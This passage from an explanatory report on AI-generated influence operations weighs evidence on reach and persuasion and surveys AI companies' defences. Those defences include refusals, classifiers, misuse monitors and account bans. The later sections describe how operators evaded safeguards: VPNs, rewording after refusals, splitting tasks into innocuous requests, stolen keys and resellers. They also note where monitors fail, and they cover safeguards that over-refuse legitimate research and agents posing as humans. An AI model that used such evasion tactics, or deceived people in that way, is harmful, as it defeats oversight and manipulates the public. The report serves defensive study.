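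These shifts are weak evidence about real people, because the researchers' formula determined how opinions could change. An AI judge rated how relevant and persuasive each post was. The formula combined those ratings with the civilian's trust in the source and several other weights to produce a new opinion score. Olejnik and colleagues state that the results do not estimate real-world persuasion. The simulation can help trace how a message could travel, but it assumes that persuasive posts from trusted sources change minds.

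The campaign was also unrealistically large, with one campaign agent for every ten civilians. On a network with a million users, that ratio would require 100,000 fake accounts, about 100 times as many as the Malaysian platform controlled.

### Objections and replies

Critics can reply that attention is scarce. Most influence operations already fail to find an audience, and more accounts would compete for the same readers. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that the Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, but they blame this partly on the cost and slowness of human operators. They argue that swarms could join small communities, adapt to each one and build trust over time, without needing a viral post.

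The 2025 commercial service tried this approach, so the strategy is realistic, but nobody has shown that it changed its targets' views. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, better coordination increased re-shares but did not make the audience more varied, which suggests that a swarm could also reach mostly people who already agree with its message.

Even where few people use the internet, a fabricated online consensus can matter if it reaches people who inform or influence others. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues report that only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and that radio was the most widely used source of news in 38 African countries surveyed. Those who are online include many journalists, officials, teachers and religious leaders. If a radio host describes a fabricated consensus as public opinion, listeners cannot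 inspect the accounts behind it, and a correction posted online may never reach them.

Platforms also have a commercial reason to act, because they lose money when users leave feeds full of bots. Schroeder and colleagues accept that this limits how bad the problem can become, but they predict that platforms will reduce fake activity only enough to keep users from leaving, because fake accounts also inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. Users who cannot recognise a swarm will not leave because of it. This account of the incentives is plausible, but it is a prediction. It also suggests that a discreet swarm would be safer from platforms than one that floods them with posts.

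People might respond to swarms by relying more on established news organisations. Schroeder and colleagues say this could make it easier to see where information comes from. But if people judge credibility by fame or follower counts, attention could shift to celebrities, politicians and large brands, making it harder for ordinary people to be heard. Others may retreat into private groups, where they meet fewer people who disagree with them. The effect on democracy depends on how open and diverse the trusted outlets are. In one survey in Mali, about 68% of journalists and media workers worried about censorship or censored themselves, so turning to established outlets there would not necessarily give people a fuller picture.

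Well-meaning groups could also respond by running their own swarms. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that these would offset malicious ones, because posts that provoke outrage, fear or group loyalty often spread further than careful ones. Malicious swarms also depend on deceiving people, impersonating them and exploiting their emotions, which responsible groups cannot ethically do.

The water example suggests another reason. If a second operator added 100 invented residents who said the water tasted fine, the two groups might cancel each other out, but the resident would still know nothing about her water. Labelling the second group as AI would remove the deception, but 100 people would no longer appear to agree. Labelled agents could still help by pointing her to a laboratory test, which is good evidence no matter how many accounts mention it.

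## Whether AI-made campaigns reach and persuade people

An influence campaign can succeed or fail at four points: how much material it produces (output), how many outsiders see it (reach), whether it changes what they believe or prefer (persuasion), and what they then do (behaviour). Changes in behaviour include voting for someone else, staying at home or joining a protest.

Success at one stage of a disinformation campaign is little evidence of success at the next. The French agency LKM, for example, published almost 9,000 articles that drew little response. People can also read a false story without believing it, or believe it and vote as they always have. A campaign can change behaviour without changing political opinions, for instance by giving voters the wrong polling date.

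The losses at each step multiply. In an invented example, a story appears in a million people's feeds and 5% of them read it. If 2% of those readers come to prefer another candidate, and half of that group vote for that candidate, the story has changed 500 votes. An operator who uses AI to write twice as many stories for the same readers may still change only about 500 votes if those readers spend no more time reading in total. Doubling the number of readers, or the share of them who are persuaded, would change 1,000.

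### A propaganda site before and after AI

The closest evidence on output comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles from other sites, mostly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, and replaced the original source's name with their own. They then switched to using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles with a chosen slant and score possible stories for importance. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) dates the switch to 20 September because some published articles contained the model's notes about its instructions.

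The researchers compared 22,889 articles from before and after the switch. With AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period without AI. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the gain. The site also covered a wider range of subjects, with more about guns and crime.

To test quality, Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, using ten from each period. Reading articles from either period made people more likely to agree with the main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The operators apparently published more articles without a noticeable loss of quality.

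The comparison does not isolate the effect of AI, because the operators began taking many stories from Fox News at the same time. Ten articles per period is also a small sample, and a non-significant difference does not prove that the two sets were equally persuasive.

The survey doesn't measure reach either, since everyone in it had to read an article. DC Weekly's most successful story was a false one that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users and members of the US Congress repeated it. It was one of only about a dozen carefully invented stories. AI helped most with the thousands of rewritten articles, which needed the fewest readers because they mainly made the site look like a real newspaper.

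### Who sees a campaign

The best-known study of a campaign's reach covers one that predates this use of language models. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) linked surveys of nearly 1,500 American Twitter users to the posts from Russian accounts that appeared in their feeds before the 2016 election. They found that 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in political attitudes, polarisation or voting. The most exposed users were mostly strong Republicans, who had less reason than other voters to change their minds about Donald Trump. Ordinary news outlets and American politicians also filled far more of people's feeds than the Russian accounts did.

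A survey of this size could have missed a small effect, and the study did not cover Facebook or Russia's release of stolen Democratic emails. The study is still good evidence that millions of posts can reach mostly people who already agree with them.

A newer study measured conversation instead of individual exposure and found much greater reach. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who also worked on the DC Weekly study, describe it in an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. They followed 11 invented stories about Zelenskyy buying luxury goods, which a Russian campaign called Storm-1516 had spread through social media influencers. Each story contained a word that hardly anyone had used about Zelenskyy before, such as "Cartier", so the researchers could count the posts on X that mentioned both him and that word. In the week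 after a story appeared, it accounted for about 8% of all posts about him on average.

Linvill argues that the campaign is trying to change what people talk about, not what they believe. On this view, a story can succeed even if nobody changes their mind, because politicians may mistake the conversation for public opinion. But the 8% measures only attention, since a post debunking the Cartier story counts the same as one repeating it. It also doesn't show how much AI contributed, because the campaign spread its stories as an advertiser might, through influencers who already had followers.

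### AI in the 2026 midterms

American political campaigns spent heavily on AI-made advertisements before the elections of 3 November 2026. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 of them worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. One showed a Republican candidate for governor embracing Hillary Clinton (Xinhua, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?*, 2026). The final total was $187 million, and Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the advertisements (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

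An advertisement that names its sponsor is not an influence operation under Anthropic's definition, even if it depicts an event that never happened. Viewers may still not realise that the event is invented. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose the use of AI.

These campaigns could buy the audience that most covert operators lack, but they seem to have gained little from it. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists were still learning how to use AI after heavy losses. James Talarico, a Democrat who was among the candidates most often shown in deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes of real people), won the Texas Senate race.

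Election results are a poor test of advertising, however. Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes, and a losing party's advertisements may have reduced its losses. A better test would compare voters who saw an advertisement with similar voters who did not.

*Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that in mid-October US officials feared the three countries would use AI to plan campaigns against the midterms, but it was unclear whether they were doing so. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. The research company Graphika linked it to the foreign group Storm-1516.

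The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* puts the video's audience at more than 850,000 people in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation. Chatbots have few reliable sources on such a new story, and they did better with older falsehoods. In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, Bode and Groome (2026) describe tests in which six chatbots showed promise in rejecting election conspiracy theories.

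It is hard to say how many voters heard the accusation against Talarico from a chatbot. Bode and Groome cite a Pew survey in which only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. But a survey by political consultants, reported by Xinhua, found that about two in five voters had received election details through an AI search summary. Both figures can be right, because a search engine may show a summary to people who never asked for one. Neither survey measured whether anyone saw or believed the accusation.

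### What experiments on persuasion have found

Experiments can measure persuasion directly because researchers decide who sees what. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3, an early language model, could write propaganda almost as persuasive as real propaganda. Among more than 8,000 American participants, about 24% of those who had read no article agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 47% of those who read real propaganda articles and about 44% of those who read GPT-3's articles on the same subjects.

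AI can also disguise repetition by rewording a message. People tend to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before, so propagandists post the same message from many accounts. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,200 Americans, some of whom saw such messages reworded by ChatGPT. The reworded messages made people think that more of the public believed the false story, but identical copies did not. This supports one part of the argument about fabricated consensus, though thinking that others believe a story is different from coming to believe it oneself.

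In a conversation, a model can answer a person's own objections. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people held short debates with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics.

When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that a participant moved towards its position were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. This means that GPT-4 won 64.4% of the comparisons that were not ties, compared with the 50% expected if it and the human opponents were equally persuasive. The margin of error extends from about 56% to 72%, so the advantage could be modest or large. Without the personal details, GPT-4 had no statistically reliable advantage over people.

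That result suggests profiling could make propaganda much more persuasive, but a far larger study found otherwise. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement after a model tried to change their minds, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

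Personalisation increased persuasion by less than one percentage point on average. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. The most effective instructions told the model to supply a lot of facts and evidence. With the extra training, a small open-weight model became about as persuasive as an ordinary version of GPT-4o, so an operator would not need one of the best commercial models.

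Hackenburg and colleagues' result on personalisation is the more reliable guide for mass political persuasion because their sample was much larger. Using a stolen voter database to tailor arguments may therefore make them only slightly more convincing. The database could still help an operator decide whom to contact, or supply the private details needed to impersonate someone's friend.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had voters talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. Among 2,306 Americans, a model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A model that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530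 participants in Canada and 2,118 in Poland, the model moved opposing voters about ten points towards its candidate.

The American effect was several times larger than the effects researchers have usually measured for television advertisements. But a voter whose preference for Trump falls from 90 to 86 out of 100 will probably still vote for him. The shift matters most for people near the middle of the scale, who may be a small share of the electorate. The study measured voters' stated preferences and intentions, not how they voted.

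### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims made by AI models and found that the training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Their most persuasive setup changed people's agreement by about 16 percentage points, compared with about nine for an average setup, but about 30% of its checkable claims were inaccurate.

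The falsehoods may not be why people were persuaded. The persuasive models made many more factual claims, and a model that has to keep producing statistics may run out of true ones. Lin and colleagues likewise found that the models relied mostly on facts and evidence, and were much less persuasive when told not to use them. In all three countries, models that supported the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told every model to be truthful.

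Honest campaigns can benefit from the same ability. David Rand, who worked on both studies, says in *The Persuasion Machine* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026) that chatbots can also durably reduce belief in conspiracy theories by presenting evidence. Dishonest operators have an advantage, though, because they can invent as many facts as they need. Checking each claim helps, but few people can check 20 claims during a ten-minute conversation.

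### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who, unlike the participants in these experiments, had not agreed to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran AI-controlled accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to comments that change their view.

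According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), the system behind the accounts generated 16 possible replies to each post, had a language model judge them in a tournament, and published the winner after a random delay. Some replies were generic, and others came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. A third kind used the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from their earlier posts.

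The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had ended, and the moderators made it public on 26 April 2025. Users objected that the researchers had not asked for their consent, had broken the forum's ban on undisclosed AI, and had used a system that profiled them. They were also angry that the accounts had used invented identities, some linked to trauma. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the draft paper was taken down, and the study's principal investigator received a formal warning.

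According to the draft, the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments. There is little other evidence on how well agents persuade people who think they are talking to a person. The same agents would probably be less persuasive elsewhere, because users of r/changemyview ask strangers to challenge them and are expected to read the answers. The system also chose the best of 16 drafts, while most people write one. Some users pointed out that the researchers could not be sure every poster was human.

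Reddit let the moderators release the comments, which gave Jaidka and Ahmed 1,532 to analyse. They used a language model to label the tactics in each comment:

| Tactic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreed with or corrected the other person | 93.3% |
| Conceded a point or partly agreed | 72.6% |
| Cited an outside source, such as a law or a study | 74.8% |
| Appealed to personal experience | 64.7% |
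| Referred to the other person's identity | 46.1% |
| Claimed an identity of its own | 42.9% |
| Claimed formal expertise or training | 3.9% |

The identities claimed in 657 comments were all false, because a language model has no profession, nationality or history of illness. The agents seldom claimed formal qualifications and mostly posed as people with relevant experience, which is harder to check. The comments often cited outside sources, which is consistent with the laboratory finding that models persuade with information. But the labels recorded only that a comment cited a source, not whether the source existed or supported the argument.

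In earlier studies of the same forum, most human comments made no claim to authority. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the agents argued quite differently from people. The comparison would be more convincing if they had also labelled human comments from the same threads. They also emphasise how often the agents exploited confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but they found it in only 24.4% of comments, less often than four of the other seven mental shortcuts they looked for.

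The analysis cannot show which tactics worked, including whether the profiling helped, because the released data do not record which model wrote a comment or whether it used personal information.

### From the laboratory to real campaigns

Sceptics can accept these experiments and still doubt that AI-made propaganda changes much. Participants in a laboratory have to read the article or finish the conversation, whereas most campaigns never find an audience. People scrolling through a feed can ignore a stranger, and during an election they will also hear from the other side. Before Moldova's parliamentary election, the security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the many Russian operations were unlikely to have had substantial success in shaping public opinion.

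Influence may build up slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues found that more than a third of a conversation's effect remained a month later, so the effects of repeated conversations could add up. But each one could also have less effect than the last, once a person has heard the main arguments. Nobody has tested this by following people through months of contact with covert agents.

Some campaigns may also succeed without persuading anyone. NIAC's *Engineered Fear* argues that online operations against Iranian Americans who opposed war were meant to exhaust and isolate them until they stopped speaking publicly. NIAC is an advocacy group for Iranian Americans, and its supporters are among the people it describes as targets, so its account of the motive needs independent evidence. Engagement figures would miss this harm, since people driven off a platform leave no comments to count. Researchers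 could measure it by checking whether targets post less or close their accounts after an attack.

AI-made campaigns may also reduce trust. Recorded Future warned that the Russian operations in Moldova could still damage public trust and the integrity of the media. According to Bode and Groome, American election officials consider trust their most valuable asset and worry that AI-generated content will undermine it. These concerns are reasons to measure trust before and after campaigns, but they don't show that it has fallen. Trust can also fall for other reasons, including real corruption and exaggerated warnings about disinformation.

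Renée DiResta, who studies influence operations at Georgetown University, assessed the evidence in October 2026 in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026). She writes that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains an open question whether the campaigns influence public opinion. The DC Weekly study supports her on quantity, but its evidence on quality is mixed because the articles became more varied but no more convincing. Her caution about public opinion is justified, because the experiments tested individuals who were paying attention, and the studies of real campaigns mostly measured reach.

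The sceptics' point about attention applies least to private conversations with someone the target already trusts. When an agent impersonated the Iranian activist's Telegram account, his contacts had no reason to ignore the messages. They gave the agent the kind of attention that researchers normally have to arrange, though no one has measured whether the messages changed their views.

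## What AI companies can detect and stop

AI companies can sometimes stop an operation before it harms anyone, because many operators plan and build their operations with the companies' models. The companies' first defences are the models' refusals and rules about who may use the models. They also run classifiers (separate programs that check requests and answers), monitor whole accounts, investigate suspicious ones, ban operators and warn other companies.

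### Access rules and customer checks

Anthropic does not offer Claude in Iran, but staff at Iranian propaganda institutions got around the block with VPNs and foreign phone numbers. They told Claude where they worked, which helped Anthropic identify them. When its systems detect signs of abuse, such as reselling access, Anthropic can require users to prove their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. These identity checks make new accounts harder to obtain but do little against someone using a real customer's account.

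Anthropic also limits access to its models' most dangerous capabilities. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but organisations have to apply for Mythos through a verification programme. Vetting can confirm that an applicant is a real security company, but it can't establish what every employee will do with the model. It also has little effect on propaganda or profiling, because the restrictions concern cybersecurity and biology.

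### How often models refuse

Models refuse most openly harmful requests. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful requests about elections and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. In simulated conversations that copied the step-by-step tactics of influence operators, the rates fell to 94% for Opus and 90% for Sonnet.

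Blocking 94% of attempts offers less protection when an operator can keep trying. If each conversation has a 6% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, an operator who makes 12 attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. But repeated attempts also leave a record that the company can find by looking at the whole account.

Anthropic also tested whether models would plan and run an entire influence campaign on their own. Its latest models refused nearly every task. With the safeguards removed, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, so the refusals stopped work the models were largely able to do. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, Mythos Preview refused from the start because the tasks plainly broke Anthropic's rules. The test is therefore good evidence of how models respond to operators who reveal what they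 are doing, but weak evidence of how they respond to those who hide it. The profiling agent IcebergExplorer, for example, hid what it was doing by splitting up its work.

Operators can also change a request after a refusal. The operator of the radio operation in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to attributing claims to anonymous sources. The refusal did not end the operation, but it may have protected the people the operator wanted to name.

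Newer models are not always better at refusing. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often. It was also more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that users could not prove. This weakness is worrying because both the 2025 extortionist and the espionage group GTG-1002 claimed to be running authorised security tests.

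### Harmless-looking parts

A classifier can block a request even when the model would have answered it. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models have classifiers that block prohibited work, such as developing ransomware or extracting data in bulk, as soon as someone asks for it. Blocking works best when the request itself reveals the purpose.

Many requests that contribute to misuse look harmless on their own. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation that used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. Its operators asked ChatGPT to extract usernames, add and remove links, and format data for worksheets. A charity updating its contact list might ask for the same things. Summarising someone's posts, searching for similar profiles and ranking the results are also ordinary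 tasks, but together they can reveal who is behind a pseudonym. A company that blocked these tasks would stop far more legitimate work than misuse.

Even a complete conversation sometimes shows no sign of misuse. In April 2026, Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps, where they talked to at least 25,000 users over two weeks. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing or companion app. The studio deceived users through its advertising, which said that everyone on the apps was human, so no single exchange with Claude revealed the deception.

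*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests whether automated monitors can recognise a harmful task from the whole sequence of requests. It uses 582 harmful tasks, each divided into three to thirteen innocuous-looking requests, and 583 harmless sequences for comparison. A language model played the agent and simulated the results from its tools. Monitors that judged the agent's actions rated a random harmful run as more suspicious than a random harmless one about 95% of the time.

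The monitors were much worse at detecting when a run became harmful. In one example, an agent decides to send a phishing email at message 25 and passes stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt someone who had not yet done anything wrong, while one at message 71 would be too late to protect the data. All 17 monitor versions that Pramod and colleagues tested did poorly at raising their first alarm after the first harmful step but before the attack was complete. Such monitors may be more useful for finding accounts to ban than for stopping a theft in progress.

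In these tests, the monitor could read every request in a task, but real operators may divide a task among several accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that if a company can't reliably link requests from the same person, it can't both stop tasks divided this way and keep wrongful blocks low.

### Patterns across an account

Reviewing an account's activity over weeks can reveal misuse that isn't visible in a single conversation. One request for a batch of headlines is unremarkable, but the Bangladeshi operator's repeated, identical batches pointed to a fake news operation. The operator also switched between accounts, partly to avoid detection, so each account contained only part of the pattern.

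What a hacker uses AI to do inside a victim's network is a better sign of how dangerous that hacker is than the number of techniques they use, which is a poor one. Guru and colleagues found that the few operators who used AI to move between machines in a victim's network had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Anthropic is developing ways to detect long autonomous runs and attacks in which the model selects the next step.

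Automated systems can flag a suspicious account, but human investigators can compare it with evidence from outside the company. Anthropic's investigators connected the French agency LKM's supposedly independent news sites to one Claude account by finding that the sites shared a hosting setup. Claude's records alone would have shown someone requesting articles in a fixed format, which a legitimate publisher might also do.

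### Stolen keys and resellers

Account monitoring works best when an account belongs to one person or organisation. A software developer usually connects to a model with an access key, a secret code the AI company uses to identify which account to charge. Someone who steals the key can use the model at the owner's expense, and the activity appears to come from the owner.

The French-speaking hacktivist searched for keys that companies had left exposed and used them, which mixed the campaign's requests with those of the keys' owners. Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An AI company may notice when someone suddenly uses a retailer's account to probe other companies' systems, but the change is harder to recognise if the retailer also runs security tests. Cancelling the key stops the thief but may also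 interrupt the retailer's service.

Resellers cause the opposite problem, because many people can use one account. They buy or steal access and resell it, often to people in countries where the company does not operate. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. An investigator who assumed one person had written all the messages would badly misunderstand them.

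Buyers of resold access can also become victims. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group called GTG-50021 sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. Some of the accounts that appear in an investigation may therefore belong to people who were only trying to buy cheap access.

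None of these defences applies fully to an open-weight model running on the operator's own computer. The model's developer may have trained it to refuse harmful requests, but no company can monitor the conversation, review the account or ban the operator.

### The tip that exposed the Kenyan campaign

AI companies and social media platforms see different parts of an influence operation. Anthropic could see that one marketer in Kenya, labelled GTG-54004, had requested a whole set of supposedly spontaneous political posts. A platform sees separate posts that could come from many people, but it can see which accounts publish them and who replies, which Anthropic cannot.

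Anthropic found the marketer through a tip from OpenAI, which had noticed a returning operator on its own service. Anthropic then searched its accounts for signs of coordinated activity in Kenya. It found that the marketer supplied the topics, talking points and hashtags, and Claude turned them into posts of the right length. In several sessions, Claude packaged the posts so the marketer could copy them all at once. Anthropic removed the account and built a detector based on the marketer's behaviour.

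The case is good evidence that sharing can expose an operator who uses more than one company's models. It is weaker evidence that sharing prevented harm, because the campaign had found no real audience. The campaign might have grown before Kenya's 2027 election, however.

Platforms and outside researchers can also provide the first clue. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) describes a Russian campaign that the company began investigating after reading a threat report by Meta, which owns Facebook. A tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group led Anthropic to the radio operation in the Central African Republic.

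Sharing information between companies matters more as operators combine models from different companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that operators increasingly appear to do this, and that one used ChatGPT to write instructions for generating videos, apparently for other companies' models. A company that sees only the instructions may not know where the video appears, and the company whose model makes the video may not know about the rest of the campaign.

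### Whether bans last

The operator behind Stop News came back after OpenAI banned it. OpenAI first disclosed the ban in October 2024, and a year later *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reported that the company had banned more of the operator's accounts. By then, the operator was writing about Africa and the United Kingdom and using other companies' AI tools to make videos for YouTube.

Some operators return much sooner. In May 2026, Anthropic banned a platform that secretly gave virologists in unsupported countries access to its models. The platform's operators regained access within days, and within weeks they were developing it through new accounts under new identities. They also changed it to send biology questions to more permissive models. A propaganda firm that loses its account could use the same kinds of resellers and false identities.

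Strong safeguards can reduce misuse of one model, but they may also shift it to less protected models, including those of other companies. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that was using Claude's answers to train its own models without permission, gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model because the safeguards made its attempts less successful. Its employees moved to an older Claude model and one from another American company, which they believed had weaker protection.

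These cases can't show how often banned operators return. Companies learn only about those they catch again, so they can't tell operators who gave up from those who returned unnoticed. A ban also comes too late to stop software that is already finished, such as the Malian surveillance system.

### False alarms and privacy

Misuse is rare, so even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 out of a million agent runs are harmful and a monitor catches 90 of them. If it also flags 10% of the harmless runs, the most Pramod and colleagues allowed in their tests, it will produce almost 100,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 1,100 will be correct. If it flags just 0.1% of the harmless runs, about one alarm in 12 will be correct, and human reviewers could handle the alarms much more easily.

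Security researchers are especially likely to trigger these alarms, because they search for the same flaws as criminals. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's classifiers block some harmless cybersecurity work as a precaution. Its Cyber Verification Program lets approved defenders continue, but an independent researcher may find it harder than an established company to prove a legitimate purpose. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that safeguards also made it harder for independent evaluators to measure what Fable 5 could do, because some of their questions were refused or sent to an older model.

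Stricter refusals can also affect legitimate users. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Companies can loosen safeguards that prove too strict. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, which suggests that it considered most of the earlier blocks unnecessary.

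Legitimate journalism can also resemble misuse. A reporter investigating a disinformation network may give a model hundreds of false stories to compare. Another, checking a leaked party database, may ask it to find prominent donors. Without information about their purpose, a classifier could flag either reporter for misuse. Anyone who then reviews the account may see unpublished work or the name of a confidential source, so a false alarm can harm a journalist even if the company never blocks a request.

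Monitoring also requires companies to keep records of what people write. According to Natural20, Anthropic requires Fable 5 users to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the company will use this data to manage malicious activity better, not to train new models. Deleting conversations immediately would protect users' privacy better but make slow campaigns harder to recognise. The virology platform hid its users' requests by using a service that kept no records.

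An AI company may read data from people who do not know they are using its model. Anthropic found that over ten days Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had secretly forwarded to Claude almost 300,000 requests from users of its Kimi models, some containing sensitive information. The discovery exposed a serious abuse, but it also showed that Anthropic had received private material from people who had never chosen to use Claude.

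### Legal duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has set rules for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The main risks listed in the code include cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so it covers some of the misuse described here.

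California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which creates similar duties, does not take effect until January 2027.

Anthropic uses one compliance framework for both the California law and the EU code. Anthropic says the framework assesses the risks of cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Profiling and surveillance are not among those risks, but the company's own usage policy, which it can change, prohibits both without people's consent.

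These laws are better suited to preventing disasters than to stopping small abuses. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company that overlooked the Kenyan marketer or a stalker compiling a dossier would probably not violate that law. Companies therefore still decide how hard to look for much of this misuse. Members of Congress have proposed federal rules for advanced AI, but none has become law.

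## Detecting coordinated accounts and telling agents from people

AI companies can read what an operator asks a model to do, but social media platforms usually see only the resulting accounts. Platforms can compare accounts to find groups that secretly act together, or examine each account for signs that software runs it. They can also ask for proof of where an account or post comes from, which creates problems for people who need to stay anonymous.

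### Similarity that chance cannot explain

Coordination detection looks for accounts that are too similar to be independent. For example, two people who have never met are unlikely to share many of the same links, though they may share one.

Suppose that 10,000 accounts each share 20 links, chosen at random from 10,000 links in circulation. Two accounts will have 20 × 20 / 10,000 = 0.04 links in common on average. The chance that they have exactly k in common is

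P(k) = C(20, k) × C(9,980, 20 − k) / C(10,000, 20)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The chance of three or more is about 1 in 130,000. That sounds like proof of coordination, but 10,000 accounts form almost 50 million pairs, so about 380 innocent pairs will share three links by accident.

| Links in common | Chance for one innocent pair | Innocent pairs expected among 10,000 accounts |
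|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 1 in 130,000 | 380 |
| 4 or more | 1 in 18 million | 3 |
| 5 or more | 1 in 3.5 billion | 0.01 |

A threshold of five removes nearly all the accidental matches. It also misses fake accounts that have only three or four links in common.

But real people do not choose links at random. During a war or an election, many read the same few stories. If the 10,000 accounts chose from the same 500 links, about 32,000 innocent pairs would share five or more. Detectors therefore have to compare accounts with what is normal at the time. They can also give more weight to obscure links, as the Netflix re-identification method did with obscure films. And they can look for larger groups, because fifty accounts that all match one another are much harder to explain as coincidence than a few scattered pairs.

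Even a perfect calculation would show only that the accounts are not independent. Trade union members who share links from their union's newsletter will post very similar material without deceiving anyone. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that genuine grassroots campaigns, which often come in sudden bursts, are hard to distinguish from malicious coordination. A platform still has to find out whether the accounts are pretending to be unconnected.

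### When every message is worded differently

A language model can weaken these signals by rewriting the message for every account. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how much this matters on Telegram, a messaging app where channels broadcast to subscribers and forward each other's posts. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels between March and August 2025, about a fifth of them on the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran. They then added campaigns written by a language model, so they knew which channels belonged to each campaign.

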